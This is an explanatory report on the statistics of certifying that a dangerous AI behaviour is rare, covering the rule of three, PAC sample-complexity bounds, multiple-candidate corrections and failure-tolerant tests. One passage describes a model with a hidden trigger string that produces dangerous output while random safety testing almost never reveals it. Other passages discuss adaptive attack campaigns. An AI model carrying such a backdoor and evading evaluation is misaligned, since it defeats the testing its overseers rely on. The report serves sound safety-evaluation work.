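# How many safety tests certify that a dangerous AI behaviour is rare: PAC sample-complexity bounds and their assumptions

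## What it means to certify that a behaviour is rare

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually runs the model on many requests and checks the answers for dangerous ones, such as working instructions for a weapon. Suppose a model has answered 3,000 requests, a random sample of what its users ask, and none of the answers was dangerous. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 request in 1,000 gets a dangerous answer. It cannot say that the model never gives one, because the next request might produce one.

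Surgeons faced the same problem earlier. During the boom in keyhole surgery, they reported series of operations without a single death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, its true risk may still be as high as 3/n. This "rule of three" gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval and works for n above 30. So 300 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 1 in 100, and 3,000 harmless answers from a model are compatible with a harmful answer rate of 1 in 1,000.

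The arithmetic is short, but whether a developer may use it depends on what the developer counted and where the requests came from.

### What a certificate has to fix

A trial is the unit that the evaluator counts once. The rate, p, is the probability that one trial from a stated distribution shows the dangerous behaviour. A clean run is a set of n trials in which the behaviour did not appear. The evaluator picks a threshold, ε, and wants to claim that p is below it. That claim is a certificate if the procedure behind it is wrong with probability at most δ. A δ of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

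Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate depends on how the tester elicits, samples and scores the outputs, as well as on the model. Changing any of these methods changes the rate even when the model stays the same. A certificate therefore has to specify the behaviour and its grader, the trial, the distribution of inputs, and the values of ε and δ.

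The grader is the person or model that labels each output as showing the behaviour or not. A strict grader that flags borderline answers will produce a higher rate than one that flags only complete recipes. Missed dangerous answers are a more serious problem, because they make the model look safer than it is. If the grader catches only half of them, a run of 3,000 outputs with none flagged limits the rate of caught answers to 1 in 1,000, but the true rate only to 1 in 500. Such a result deserves questions similar to those that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing the harms of treatments, tells medical reviewers to ask about any report of zero events: how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

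The trial can be a prompt, a single response, a conversation or a whole attack campaign, and a rate measured for one doesn't apply to the others. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 per response, a conversation of 50 responses has about a 1 in 20 chance of containing a dangerous one, if the responses are independent. The choice of unit matters even more for attacks. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one in light of the last reply, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial. Counting each probe as a separate trial would overstate the sample size a hundredfold.

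The evaluator draws inputs from a test distribution, Q, while real users' inputs come from a deployment distribution, P. A clean run limits the behaviour's rate under Q, but it limits the rate under P only if the two distributions match or the evaluator has some other reason to connect them. For example, three thousand clean answers to English requests don't, on their own, limit how often the behaviour occurs in Zulu.

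δ is the largest acceptable probability that the procedure certifies a model whose rate is above the threshold. If a hundred models each have a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about five of them will not show the behaviour in 3,000 trials, and the developer will certify those five by mistake. δ is easily mistaken for the probability that a certified model is dangerous, which also depends on how many of the models tested were dangerous. The 5% also assumes that the developer runs the test once. A developer who draws up to twenty fresh batches of 3,000 requests, and reports the first one in which the behaviour does not appear, gives such a model about a 64% chance of passing.

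A clean run also gives little evidence of how far below the threshold the rate is. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce the same 3,000 harmless answers about 74% of the time.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, contains a real certificate with all four parts filled in. They wanted to rule out that GPT-5.4 had brought any new kind of misaligned behaviour into ChatGPT at an appreciable rate. The behaviour was anything misaligned outside a list of 20 known categories, and the grader was an audit procedure. A trial was one reply by the model. The distribution was ChatGPT traffic from the second and third weeks after release, excluding business customers and conversations with file attachments. With about 700,000 replies and δ at 5%, the threshold was 0.00286%, or roughly 1 in 35,000, and the audit found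 no new misaligned behaviour.

That threshold is nearly seven times what the rule of three would give for 700,000 clean trials. Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would detect a new behaviour once it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Both choices make the bound looser but the claim more believable. The weak point is that the certificate depends on the audit catching every new behaviour that reaches ten appearances. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is limited, since in a retrospective test the audit would have caught one behaviour, which was fairly common.

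### Probably approximately correct

The general theory of statements with an ε and a δ comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's work on learning. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) examines when a machine can work out a rule from random examples, as people learn to recognise a table without being given a definition. Requiring a perfect rule every time would make the task hopeless, so Valiant made two allowances. The rule may be wrong on a small fraction ε of future cases, and the whole attempt may fail with a small probability δ because the random examples were unrepresentative. The framework is now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning, where "approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The sample complexity of a task is the number of random examples needed to meet both limits.

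The 1984 paper uses one parameter, h, for both allowances. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learned rule misses at most a fraction 1/h of the cases it should recognise. Valiant remarks that two separate parameters would be more precise, and later practice separated them. The separation matters for safety testing because a developer may want a threshold of one in a million but accept 95% confidence.

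Valiant's illustration is an urn holding a very large number of marbles of S types. Someone who knows S wants to draw enough marbles that the types they haven't seen together make up less than 1% of the urn. Valiant's formula gives 2,921 draws as enough for 99% confidence with ten types, whatever their proportions. Some types may remain unseen, and the guarantee is only that they are scarce. A safety tester who has seen no dangerous behaviour in thousands of tests is in much the same position, having drawn only white marbles and wanting an upper bound on the share of black ones.

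The urn example works because every draw is random and comes from the same urn. Trials like this are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no trial affects another and all come from the same distribution. A tester comes close to this by picking each request separately from a log of user traffic and starting a new conversation every time, but not by rewording the same ten requests 300 times each. For the guarantee to cover future use, future requests must come from the same distribution too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a later branch of the theory to AI graders, and its certificate also requires the test and deployment samples to share one distribution. That distribution may include hostile prompts and long conversations, but the guarantee does not extend to attacks that differ from those in the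 sample.

Valiant's learner chooses from a fixed set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class. In the realisable case, at least one rule in the class makes no errors. For example, a company training a filter for dangerous requests is in this case if some version of the filter would sort every request correctly. The agnostic case drops that assumption, so even the best available filter may block some chemistry homework or let through a cleverly worded dangerous request. An evaluator who tests one finished model does not choose among rules, and so can count its dangerous outputs without assuming either case.

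### How many trials, and how rare is rare enough

That evaluator needs about 3/ε trials, all free of the behaviour, to be 95% confident that its rate is below ε. This assumes that the trials are i.i.d. and drawn from the distribution the claim is about, and that the grader misses no instance of the behaviour. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) derives PAC bounds of this kind on a language model's probability of harmful output by sampling from the model and applying a standard confidence interval for proportions.

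Certifying a lower failure rate takes proportionally more test runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a rate of one in a billion takes three billion runs with no failures. A threshold this strict is worth considering for an AI model because people use one so many times, though few developers would set it for a drug trial or a chat log of ordinary size.

| Threshold ε | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Events a day at that rate, with one billion uses a day |
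|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 billion | 1 |

A billion uses a day is a modest assumption. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started.

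The developer with 3,000 clean answers can therefore be 95% confident only that the model will give no more than a million dangerous answers a day. That may be acceptable if the behaviour is mild rudeness. If it is usable help with a biological weapon, 1,000 such answers a day would be intolerable, and certifying even that rate, one in a million, takes three million clean trials.

These daily figures are averages. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day at a rate of one in a million, which produces one harmful output a day on average. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. The paper's approximation gives 100%, but it is inaccurate when the expected number is as large as one. With an expected 1,000 events a day, at least one is almost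 certain.

### Frequency, possibility and attack

Everything so far concerns how often a behaviour occurs in use. People also read clean test runs as evidence about whether any input can produce the behaviour, and whether an attacker can find such an input. These are three separate questions, and their answers can differ for the same model.

A model might behave well unless the request contains a trigger, a feature of the input that sets off the dangerous behaviour. If the trigger is a certain string of twelve random letters, the behaviour practically never occurs in ordinary use. A certificate that it is rare would then be correct at any threshold that is practical to test, even though an input that produces the behaviour exists. The person who planted the string can produce the behaviour in a single attempt, while an outsider would have to guess among about 95 quadrillion possibilities,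 too many to try one at a time.

No number of clean trials can establish whether a dangerous input exists. After n clean trials, the confidence interval for the rate of dangerous behaviour runs from zero to about 3/n, so the behaviour could be impossible or just very rare. Kaur compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If the behaviour is rare enough, a clean run is nearly as likely from a model that can produce it as from one that cannot, so the run is only weak evidence that the model cannot. But one dangerous output that other testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can.

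Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and a dangerous answer on another. The probability that a fixed prompt produces the behaviour is its elicitation probability, and for many prompts it is tiny but not zero. Angell and colleagues therefore treat the spread of inputs and the spread of outputs for a single input as two axes of evaluation. Since even a tiny probability means that a prompt "can" produce the behaviour, it is more useful to ask whether any prompt has an elicitation probability large enough to worry about.

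Attackers choose their prompts and adapt them to the model's responses, rather than drawing them at random from user traffic. A developer can still treat each campaign as one trial and define the rate as the share of campaigns that succeed, for attackers of a stated kind and budget. Certifying that this share is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent campaigns without a success. The result would apply only to attackers like those in the test, so it would not cover techniques published later.

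Developers treat the two jobs separately, at least in what they publish. Williams and colleagues distinguish estimating how often misbehaviour will occur in deployment, the purpose of their method, from stress-testing a model in situations that rarely arise in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It leaves those to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour slightly rarer than that would occur almost 5,000 times daily.

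## What Valiant's learning theorems prove and which part applies to testing

The tester's 3/ε is a special case of Valiant's learning theorems. Those theorems are about machines that learn rules, whereas a safety tester starts with a finished model and has no rule to learn. The theorems' proofs show when a tester can use 3/ε and when it is too small.

### What Valiant asked of a learner

Valiant wanted to show that machines could learn whole classes of rules in a reasonable number of steps, without anyone programming the rules in. Each rule uses yes-or-no features to classify cases as positive or negative. To find a rule, the learner can call two routines. EXAMPLES returns a random positive case, drawn from a natural probability distribution that is fixed but unknown to the learner. ORACLE takes a case the learner makes up and returns whether it is positive. A human expert or a database of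 past observations could serve as the oracle.

Under the 1984 definition, a class of rules is learnable if a single algorithm works for every rule in the class and every distribution of positive cases. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must find a rule that never accepts a negative case and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive ones. It must also run in polynomial time, which excludes methods that become impractically slow as the number of features grows. Valiant proved that three families of logical formulas are learnable in this sense. He also gave a reason to think that many other rules are not, which is that a good cipher is easy to compute with the key, yet an outsider can't learn to imitate it from examples.

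One of the proofs closely resembles safety testing. It covers rules made of a list of conditions, all of which a positive example must meet. A rule for recognising tables might include the condition "it has legs or it has a pedestal". The learner starts with all S possible conditions and removes each one that a positive example breaks. The probability that the next example removes a condition can only fall as the list shrinks. If it were still at least 1/h after many examples, it would have been at least 1/h throughout, and the learner should have run out of conditions. So after enough examples the probability is almost certainly below 1/h, and the remaining conditions form a good rule.

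Valiant counts L(h, S) examples as enough. This is the smallest number of trials in which an event with a chance of at least 1/h per trial will happen at least S times, except with probability below 1/h. It also gave the number of draws from the urn of marbles. With S = 1, it is the number of trials after which an event that common would almost certainly have happened at least once, which is what a tester who has seen no failures needs to know. For h = 100, that number is 459. Valiant's general formula, 2h(S + ln h), gives a looser bound of 1,121.

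Later work simplified the definition. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives the usual modern form, which has separate values for ε and δ, allows both false positives and false negatives, and sets no limit on running time. A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the same distribution as the examples. A PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule with error at most ε, whatever the distribution and whichever rule in the class is the true one.

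### The proof for a finite class

The easiest general theorem covers a hypothesis class H with a finite number of rules, |H|. The learner sees n labelled examples and outputs any rule in H that agrees with all of them. In the realisable case, at least one such rule always exists. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a proof only a few lines long.

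A rule is bad if its error is above ε. Any single bad rule labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it labels all n correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).

That bound applies to a single rule picked in advance, but the learner picks a rule because it fits the examples, and among many bad rules a few may fit by luck. The proof therefore has to bound the probability that any bad rule fits all n examples. It uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all n examples is less than |H| · e^(−εn).

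Setting this to be at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, every surviving rule has error at most ε, except with probability δ, so the learner can output any of them. The ln(1/δ) term accounts for the examples needed to reach the chosen confidence. The ln|H| term, or class term, accounts for the extra examples needed because the learner chooses a rule after seeing the data. The class term grows slowly, since squaring the number of rules only doubles it.

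### Infinite classes

Many useful classes are infinite. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what "medium build" means for men, where the true rule is a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner sees the weights and heights of random men, each labelled as medium build or not, and draws the tightest rectangle around those labelled medium build. There are infinitely many possible rectangles, so a bound that depends on ln|H| is infinite. But (4/ε) · ln(4/δ) examples are still enough, or 1,753 for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

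Rectangles are learnable because they are not flexible enough to fit every pattern of labels. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have d = 2, because an interval cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Upright rectangles have d = 4. Rules that compare a weighted sum of k features with a cut-off have d = k + 1.

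Blumer and colleagues proved that a class can be learned from a number of examples that depends only on ε and δ if and only if d is finite. When d is finite, the larger of (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε) examples is enough. For the rectangle this gives about 33,000 examples, nearly nineteen times the number from the direct argument, so the general formula is a poor guide to how much data to collect.

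*A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) shows that the dependence on d is unavoidable. In the worst case, any learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, even with unlimited computing power (for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100). In the proof, one common case has probability 1 − 8ε, and d − 1 rare cases share the remaining 8ε equally. The class can label these rare cases in every possible way. A learner with fewer examples than the bound will usually have seen no more than half of the rare cases. The labels it has seen carry no information about the others, so it can only guess those, and its average error is then at least 2ε.

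The upper bound multiplied d by a factor of about ln(1/ε) that the lower bound lacked. Hanneke closed this gap after more than 25 years with an algorithm that trains many rules on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. The algorithm needs a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, and no learner can improve on this except in the constant. The vote is necessary because a learner that must output a single rule from the class cannot, in general, remove the extra factor.

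### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic case, every rule in the class may make mistakes, so the learner can't discard a rule at its first error. It must instead compare error rates to find a rule whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible sample size as a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². It credits Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis (1974) with the first general bounds for this case, and David Haussler (1992) with developing them further.

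The square arises because chance typically moves an error rate measured on n examples about 1/√n away from the true rate. Telling a rule with 30% errors from one with 30.1% therefore takes on the order of a million examples. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value, gives n ≥ 2 · ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is 21 million examples, compared with 9,900 in the realisable case.

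Devroye and Lugosi (1995) showed that the square is unavoidable once the best rule has some fixed error rate above zero, but there are exceptions. Blumer and colleagues point out that smaller samples are enough when the rules rarely disagree with the data. Ben-David and colleagues study another exception, in which every case has one correct label but no rule in the class gets them all right. If any two rules disagree on at most K cases, the number of examples grows only as the cube root of K divided by ε, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d. This result is little help in choosing a filter for chatbot requests, because two filters can disagree on more prompts than anyone could list.

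### From learning a rule to testing a model

For testing, the rule to use is "this model never misbehaves", which labels every trial as safe. The grader supplies the true labels, so the rule is wrong on exactly those trials that show the dangerous behaviour, and its error is p, the rate of that behaviour. A clean run is a sample in which the rule matches every true label.

The evaluator chose this rule before seeing any data, so |H| = 1 and the class term, ln 1, is zero. The bound is then n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε, or 3.0/ε at 95% confidence.

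The number of trials needed does not depend on the size of the neural network, because H contains the claims the evaluator might make, not the networks the developer might have trained. A model with a trillion parameters needs as many trials as a program that gives the same refusal to every request. Training does select the model from a very large set of possible networks, but it does not use the test trials, so the selection does not change the number needed. Once the weights are fixed, every random trial shows the behaviour with the same probability p, however complicated the model is. This argument fails if test prompts leak into the training data.

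Testing also works when learning is infeasible. An evaluator could bound how often a model misbehaves even if its misbehaviour depended on a cipher that nobody could learn to imitate. However, the certificate does not identify which inputs are dangerous.

Testing uses the first step of the learning theorem's proof, which concerns a single bad rule and assumes nothing about whether any rule is perfect. The full theorem covers the realisable case, in which the true rule is guaranteed to be in the class. Hanneke notes that learning a class with only one rule then takes no examples, because a learner with one candidate already knows the answer. Similarly, a tester who assumed that "this model never misbehaves" was true would need no tests.

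No analysis of clean trials can reduce the number needed much below 3/ε. Blumer and colleagues consider two rules that give different labels only to one case, which has probability ε. A learner that never draws this case cannot tell the rules apart, and with fewer than about ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ) examples, the chance of never drawing it is above δ. The same argument applies to two models, one harmless and one that misbehaves only on that case. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a tester who runs fewer than about 2,990 random trials would pass the dangerous model more than 5% of the time. To do better, the tester needs other information, such as where failures are likely.

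### When the class term comes back

The class term applies again when the evaluator uses the test results to choose among candidates. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates, perhaps checkpoints saved during training or variants of a safeguard, runs the same test on all of them and releases one that showed no dangerous behaviour. The test must then include at least (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/ε = (6.9 + 3.0)/ε = 9.9/ε trials.

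| Candidates tested | Clean trials for 95% confidence | At a threshold of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/ε | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 5.3/ε | about 5,300 |
| 1,000 | 9.9/ε | about 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8/ε | about 16,800 |

Running 3,000 trials on each candidate is too few. If all 1,000 candidates have a rate just above 1 in 1,000, about 50 of them will show no failures by luck, and the developer will release one of those. With 9,900 trials each, a bad candidate has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of showing no failures, so the chance that any of them does is at most about 5%. The union bound holds even if the candidates tend to fail on the same prompts, so the developer can give all of them the same test.

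Choosing from a thousand candidates takes only 3.3 times as many prompts as testing one, but every candidate has to answer every prompt, which makes 9.9 million answers to generate and grade. The developer needs fewer answers if they pick one candidate on a small batch, freeze it and test it on 3,000 fresh prompts. The class term then drops out of the bound again, because the developer is testing a single rule that they fixed before seeing the new data.

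This works only if the developer accepts the result. If the favourite fails and the developer tries the next one, there are two chances to pass a bad model. With twenty attempts of 3,000 trials each, the risk rises to 64%, as in the earlier example. Allowing each attempt a twentieth of δ brings the total risk back to 5%, but each attempt then needs ln(20/0.05)/ε, or about 6,000, clean trials. A developer who expects to need several attempts should therefore set a maximum number before starting.

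Counting attempts is not enough when the developer repairs the model and then reuses the same prompts. A filter that blocks only the prompts that failed is certain to produce a clean second run, but it hardly changes the failure rate in use. There are as many possible repairs as possible failures, too many for any realistic number of trials to cover, so only trials on newly drawn prompts can show whether such a repair worked.

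Training a detector of dangerous inputs is a learning problem, so the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, d. Suppose the detector computes a weighted sum of 1,000 features of the request, so that d = 1,001, and must have an error of at most 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. The lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues is 31,250 labelled examples, while the formula of Blumer and colleagues guarantees success only at about 109 million. Both figures concern the worst possible distribution, and the gap between them is too wide for either to be much use for planning. Testing the trained detector is simpler, because about 4,600 fresh examples without a mistake are enough, whatever the value of d.

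A detector could get a perfect score on that test without being able to catch any dangerous requests. If only 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that never raises the alarm has an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which easily meets the target. Valiant's original definition avoids this problem because it measures misses as a share of the positive cases alone. A tester can do the same by drawing the test cases from dangerous requests, if a representative sample of them is available.

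Labelled examples of dangerous requests and answers are scarce, so a developer may want to train and certify on the same ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* gives a bound that allows this for AI graders. The bound uses the length of the shortest available description of what the training changed, instead of the number of rules. Choosing among 1,000 configurations adds 10 bits, which is the ln 1,000 of the finite-class bound in different units. With the paper's most compact method, the changes to a grader with 8 billion parameters fit into 80 bits, which corresponds to a class of 2^80 rules, or a class term of about 55. If such a grader made no mistakes on its training examples, the finite-class formula would require about 58/ε examples, leaving aside some overhead for the encoding. The 8 billion original parameters add nothing to the bound because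 the training didn't change them.

### A valid certificate and a likely one

A clean-run certificate does not depend on the realisable case. The certificate is true if p is below ε. If p is ε or more, n trials are all clean with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, and n is large enough to keep this below δ.

Realisability affects the chance of passing. A model with p = 0 always produces a clean run, but a model with a small positive rate does so with probability (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). With 3/ε trials, a model with half the permitted rate passes with probability e^(−1.5), or about 22%. For a 95% chance of passing, the rate has to be about 58 times lower than the threshold. Running more trials while still allowing no failures makes passing harder.

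Requiring a run with no failures thus protects the public, but it can reject a developer's model even when its failure rate is acceptably low. A test that tolerates some failures can fix this, but it needs more trials. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test for a client who buys a trained model and wants to check it without repeating the training. The client draws random cases and accepts the model if it errs on at most a fraction 0.9ε of them. With enough cases, the test has at least a 90% chance of accepting a model whose error rate is at most 0.8ε, and at least a 90% chance of rejecting one whose error rate is above ε.

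They derive the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality and get about 115/ε², or 115 million cases at a threshold of 1 in 1,000. That is far more than the client needs, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much chance variation as a fair coin produces, and counts of rare events vary much less. Accounting for this gives roughly 165/ε, or 165,000 cases. That is still 55 times as many as a clean run takes, which is a lot of extra testing just to be able to accept a model only 20% below the threshold. A developer whose model is further below the threshold needs far fewer cases.

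### Verifying is cheaper than learning, up to a point

Neither of those sample sizes depends on the VC dimension, d. Learning a rule takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε, and d can be arbitrarily large, so Goldwasser and colleagues describe the gap between learning and verifying in the realisable case as "of unbounded magnitude". The gap remains if the best rule in the class has an error of up to ε/2.

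In the agnostic case, checking a model may not need fewer samples than learning one. The seller claims that the model's error is within ε of the best that any rule in the class could achieve. The client can easily measure the model's own error, but a model that is wrong 15% of the time might be excellent for its class or very poor. To find out, the client must learn something about all the alternatives. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which messages from the seller, even a dishonest one, let the client check the claim with far fewer samples than learning would take. For another class, they prove that checking takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

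The same distinction applies to safety claims. The claim that a model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 request in 1,000 concerns only that model, and about 3,000 clean trials can support it. Testing the chosen safeguard cannot establish that no safeguard of its kind would have done noticeably better, because that claim covers every safeguard the developer could have built.

A record of how the developer trained the model also cannot replace testing. Goldwasser and colleagues note that cryptographic methods can prove to a client that a company ran the promised computation, but a model may perform badly even if its training went exactly as planned. *Refereed Learning* (2025) likewise distinguishes checking that someone ran a particular learning algorithm correctly from evaluating an opaque model whose training is unknown. Certifying that a dangerous behaviour is rare is a form of model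 evaluation.

Developers also change their models after an audit, and a certificate for one fixed model does not carry over to the next version. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extends the PAC framework to this problem. Its main example measures fairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The auditor receives a class of models the owner might switch to and labelled decisions from the current model. With probability 1 − δ, a weak auditor must find one model in that class whose fairness measure is within ε of the current model's, while a strong auditor must find all such models. Both kinds of auditing are possible for any finite class of updates, but strong auditing is impossible for classes of infinite VC dimension.

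So an auditor who wants to approve future versions in advance needs more trials for a richer class of versions, much as a learner needs more examples for a richer class. The auditor can instead test each version as it appears. If a developer releases an update every week for a year and wants at most a 5% chance that any of the 52 certificates is wrong, each version needs ln(52/0.05)/ε clean trials, or about 7,000 at a threshold ε of 1 in 1,000.

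## How many tests one fixed model needs

A model with a rate of exactly ε produces n clean trials with probability (1 − ε)^n, which must be at most δ. Taking logarithms, and turning the inequality round because ln(1 − ε) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

For small ε this is almost the same as ln(1/δ)/ε, because ln(1 − ε) is then close to −ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which the rule of three rounds to 3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule known to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The rule slightly overstates the upper limit on the risk in small samples. After 10 clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. After 30, the cut-off that Eypasch and colleagues give, it gives 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%.

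| Threshold ε | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in 1 million) | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | 29,957,322 | 46,051,700 |

Raising the confidence level increases the number of trials far less than lowering the threshold does. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes 54% more trials, and cutting the error chance to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many as 95% confidence does.

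A widely used model is hard to certify because the number of trials needed grows with the number of uses. If people will use the model N times and the developer wants to promise fewer than one expected event, the threshold is 1/N and the test needs about 3N clean trials.

Even that guarantee is weak, because the chance of at least one event in N uses may still be above 50%. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, a developer would need about 58N clean trials.

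### Tests that allow some failures

The Clopper-Pearson interval handles runs with failures. Its upper limit is the rate at which a model would show k or fewer failures in n trials with probability exactly δ. At any higher rate, so few failures would be even less likely. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report on self-driving cars from the research organisation RAND, give the formula. In this report's symbols, the tester solves

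δ = Σ (from i = 0 to k) [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i)

for n, which a computer does in an instant. With k = 0 only the term (1 − ε)^n remains, and the formula reduces to the clean-run one.

| Failures allowed | Trials for 95% confidence | At a threshold of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing at half the threshold rate | Chance of passing at a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/ε | about 3,000 | 22% | 55% |
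| 1 | 4.7/ε | about 4,700 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3/ε | about 6,300 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 7.8/ε | about 7,800 | 46% | 93% |

All four tests protect the public equally well, because each has a 5% chance of certifying a model at the threshold. The longer tests are fairer to the developer. A model with a fifth of the permitted failure rate fails the clean-run test almost half the time, but fails the test that allows three failures only 7% of the time.

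Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. If none of n tests shows the behaviour, the interval's upper limit is about 3.7/n, compared with about 3/n for a one-sided bound. Two evaluators can therefore correctly report different limits from the same data.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality asks for too much

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much larger sample size. Under this inequality, the observed rate in n trials is at least t below the true rate with probability at most e^(−2nt²). A clean run has an observed rate of zero, which is ε below the true rate for a model with rate ε, so its probability is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, that is about 1.5 million trials, 500 times the exact answer of 2,995.

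Hoeffding's inequality is correct but very loose here. A model that shows the dangerous behaviour in 1 of every 1,000 trials on average has a 5% chance of producing 3,000 clean trials. The inequality shows only that this chance is at most 99.4%.

The bound is loose because it allows for as much variation as a fair coin produces. In 3,000 tosses, the share of heads typically differs from 50% by about 0.9 percentage points, which is nine times a threshold of 0.1%. For a behaviour with a true rate p of 0.1%, the observed rate in 3,000 tests typically differs from p by only 0.06 points, because the variance of a single test, p(1 − p), shrinks along with p.

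For common behaviours, the number of trials has to grow as 1/ε², as in the agnostic case. Tests for rare behaviours can avoid this growth, and the number of trials saved increases as the threshold falls. At a threshold of one in a million, Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.5 trillion trials, while the exact formula gives three million. A developer who relied on Hoeffding's inequality might give up on a feasible test.

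The number of trials needed to estimate a rare rate to within a fixed percentage of its value also grows with 1/rate, not its square. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, however rare they are. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, this means about 96,000 trials, which is 32 times as many as a run with no failures requires but far fewer than the million given by squaring 1,000.

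### What 95% confidence means

Kalra and Paddock point out that once a tester has calculated a particular upper limit, the true rate is either below it or not, so the 95% confidence level describes the procedure that produced the limit. To turn the result into a probability that this model is safe, the tester needs to assume how common unsafe models were before the test.

Suppose 1,000 models each go through 3,000 trials. The unsafe ones show the behaviour at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and the rest never show it. If 100 are unsafe, about 5 of those pass along with all 900 safe ones, so about 0.6% of the certified models are unsafe. If 900 are unsafe, about 45 of those pass along with all 100 safe ones, so about 31% of the certified models are unsafe, even though the tests are identical and δ is 5% in both cases.

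| Share of models unsafe before the test | Share of certified models unsafe, if the others never misbehave | The same, if the others have half the threshold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 18% |
| 90% | 31% | 67% |

In the last column, the acceptable models are only just acceptable, so most of them also fail, and unsafe models make up a larger share of those that pass. But every unsafe model in the table is exactly at the threshold, where it is most likely to pass. A model with three times the threshold rate would pass only about once in 8,000 attempts.

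### Adding prior knowledge

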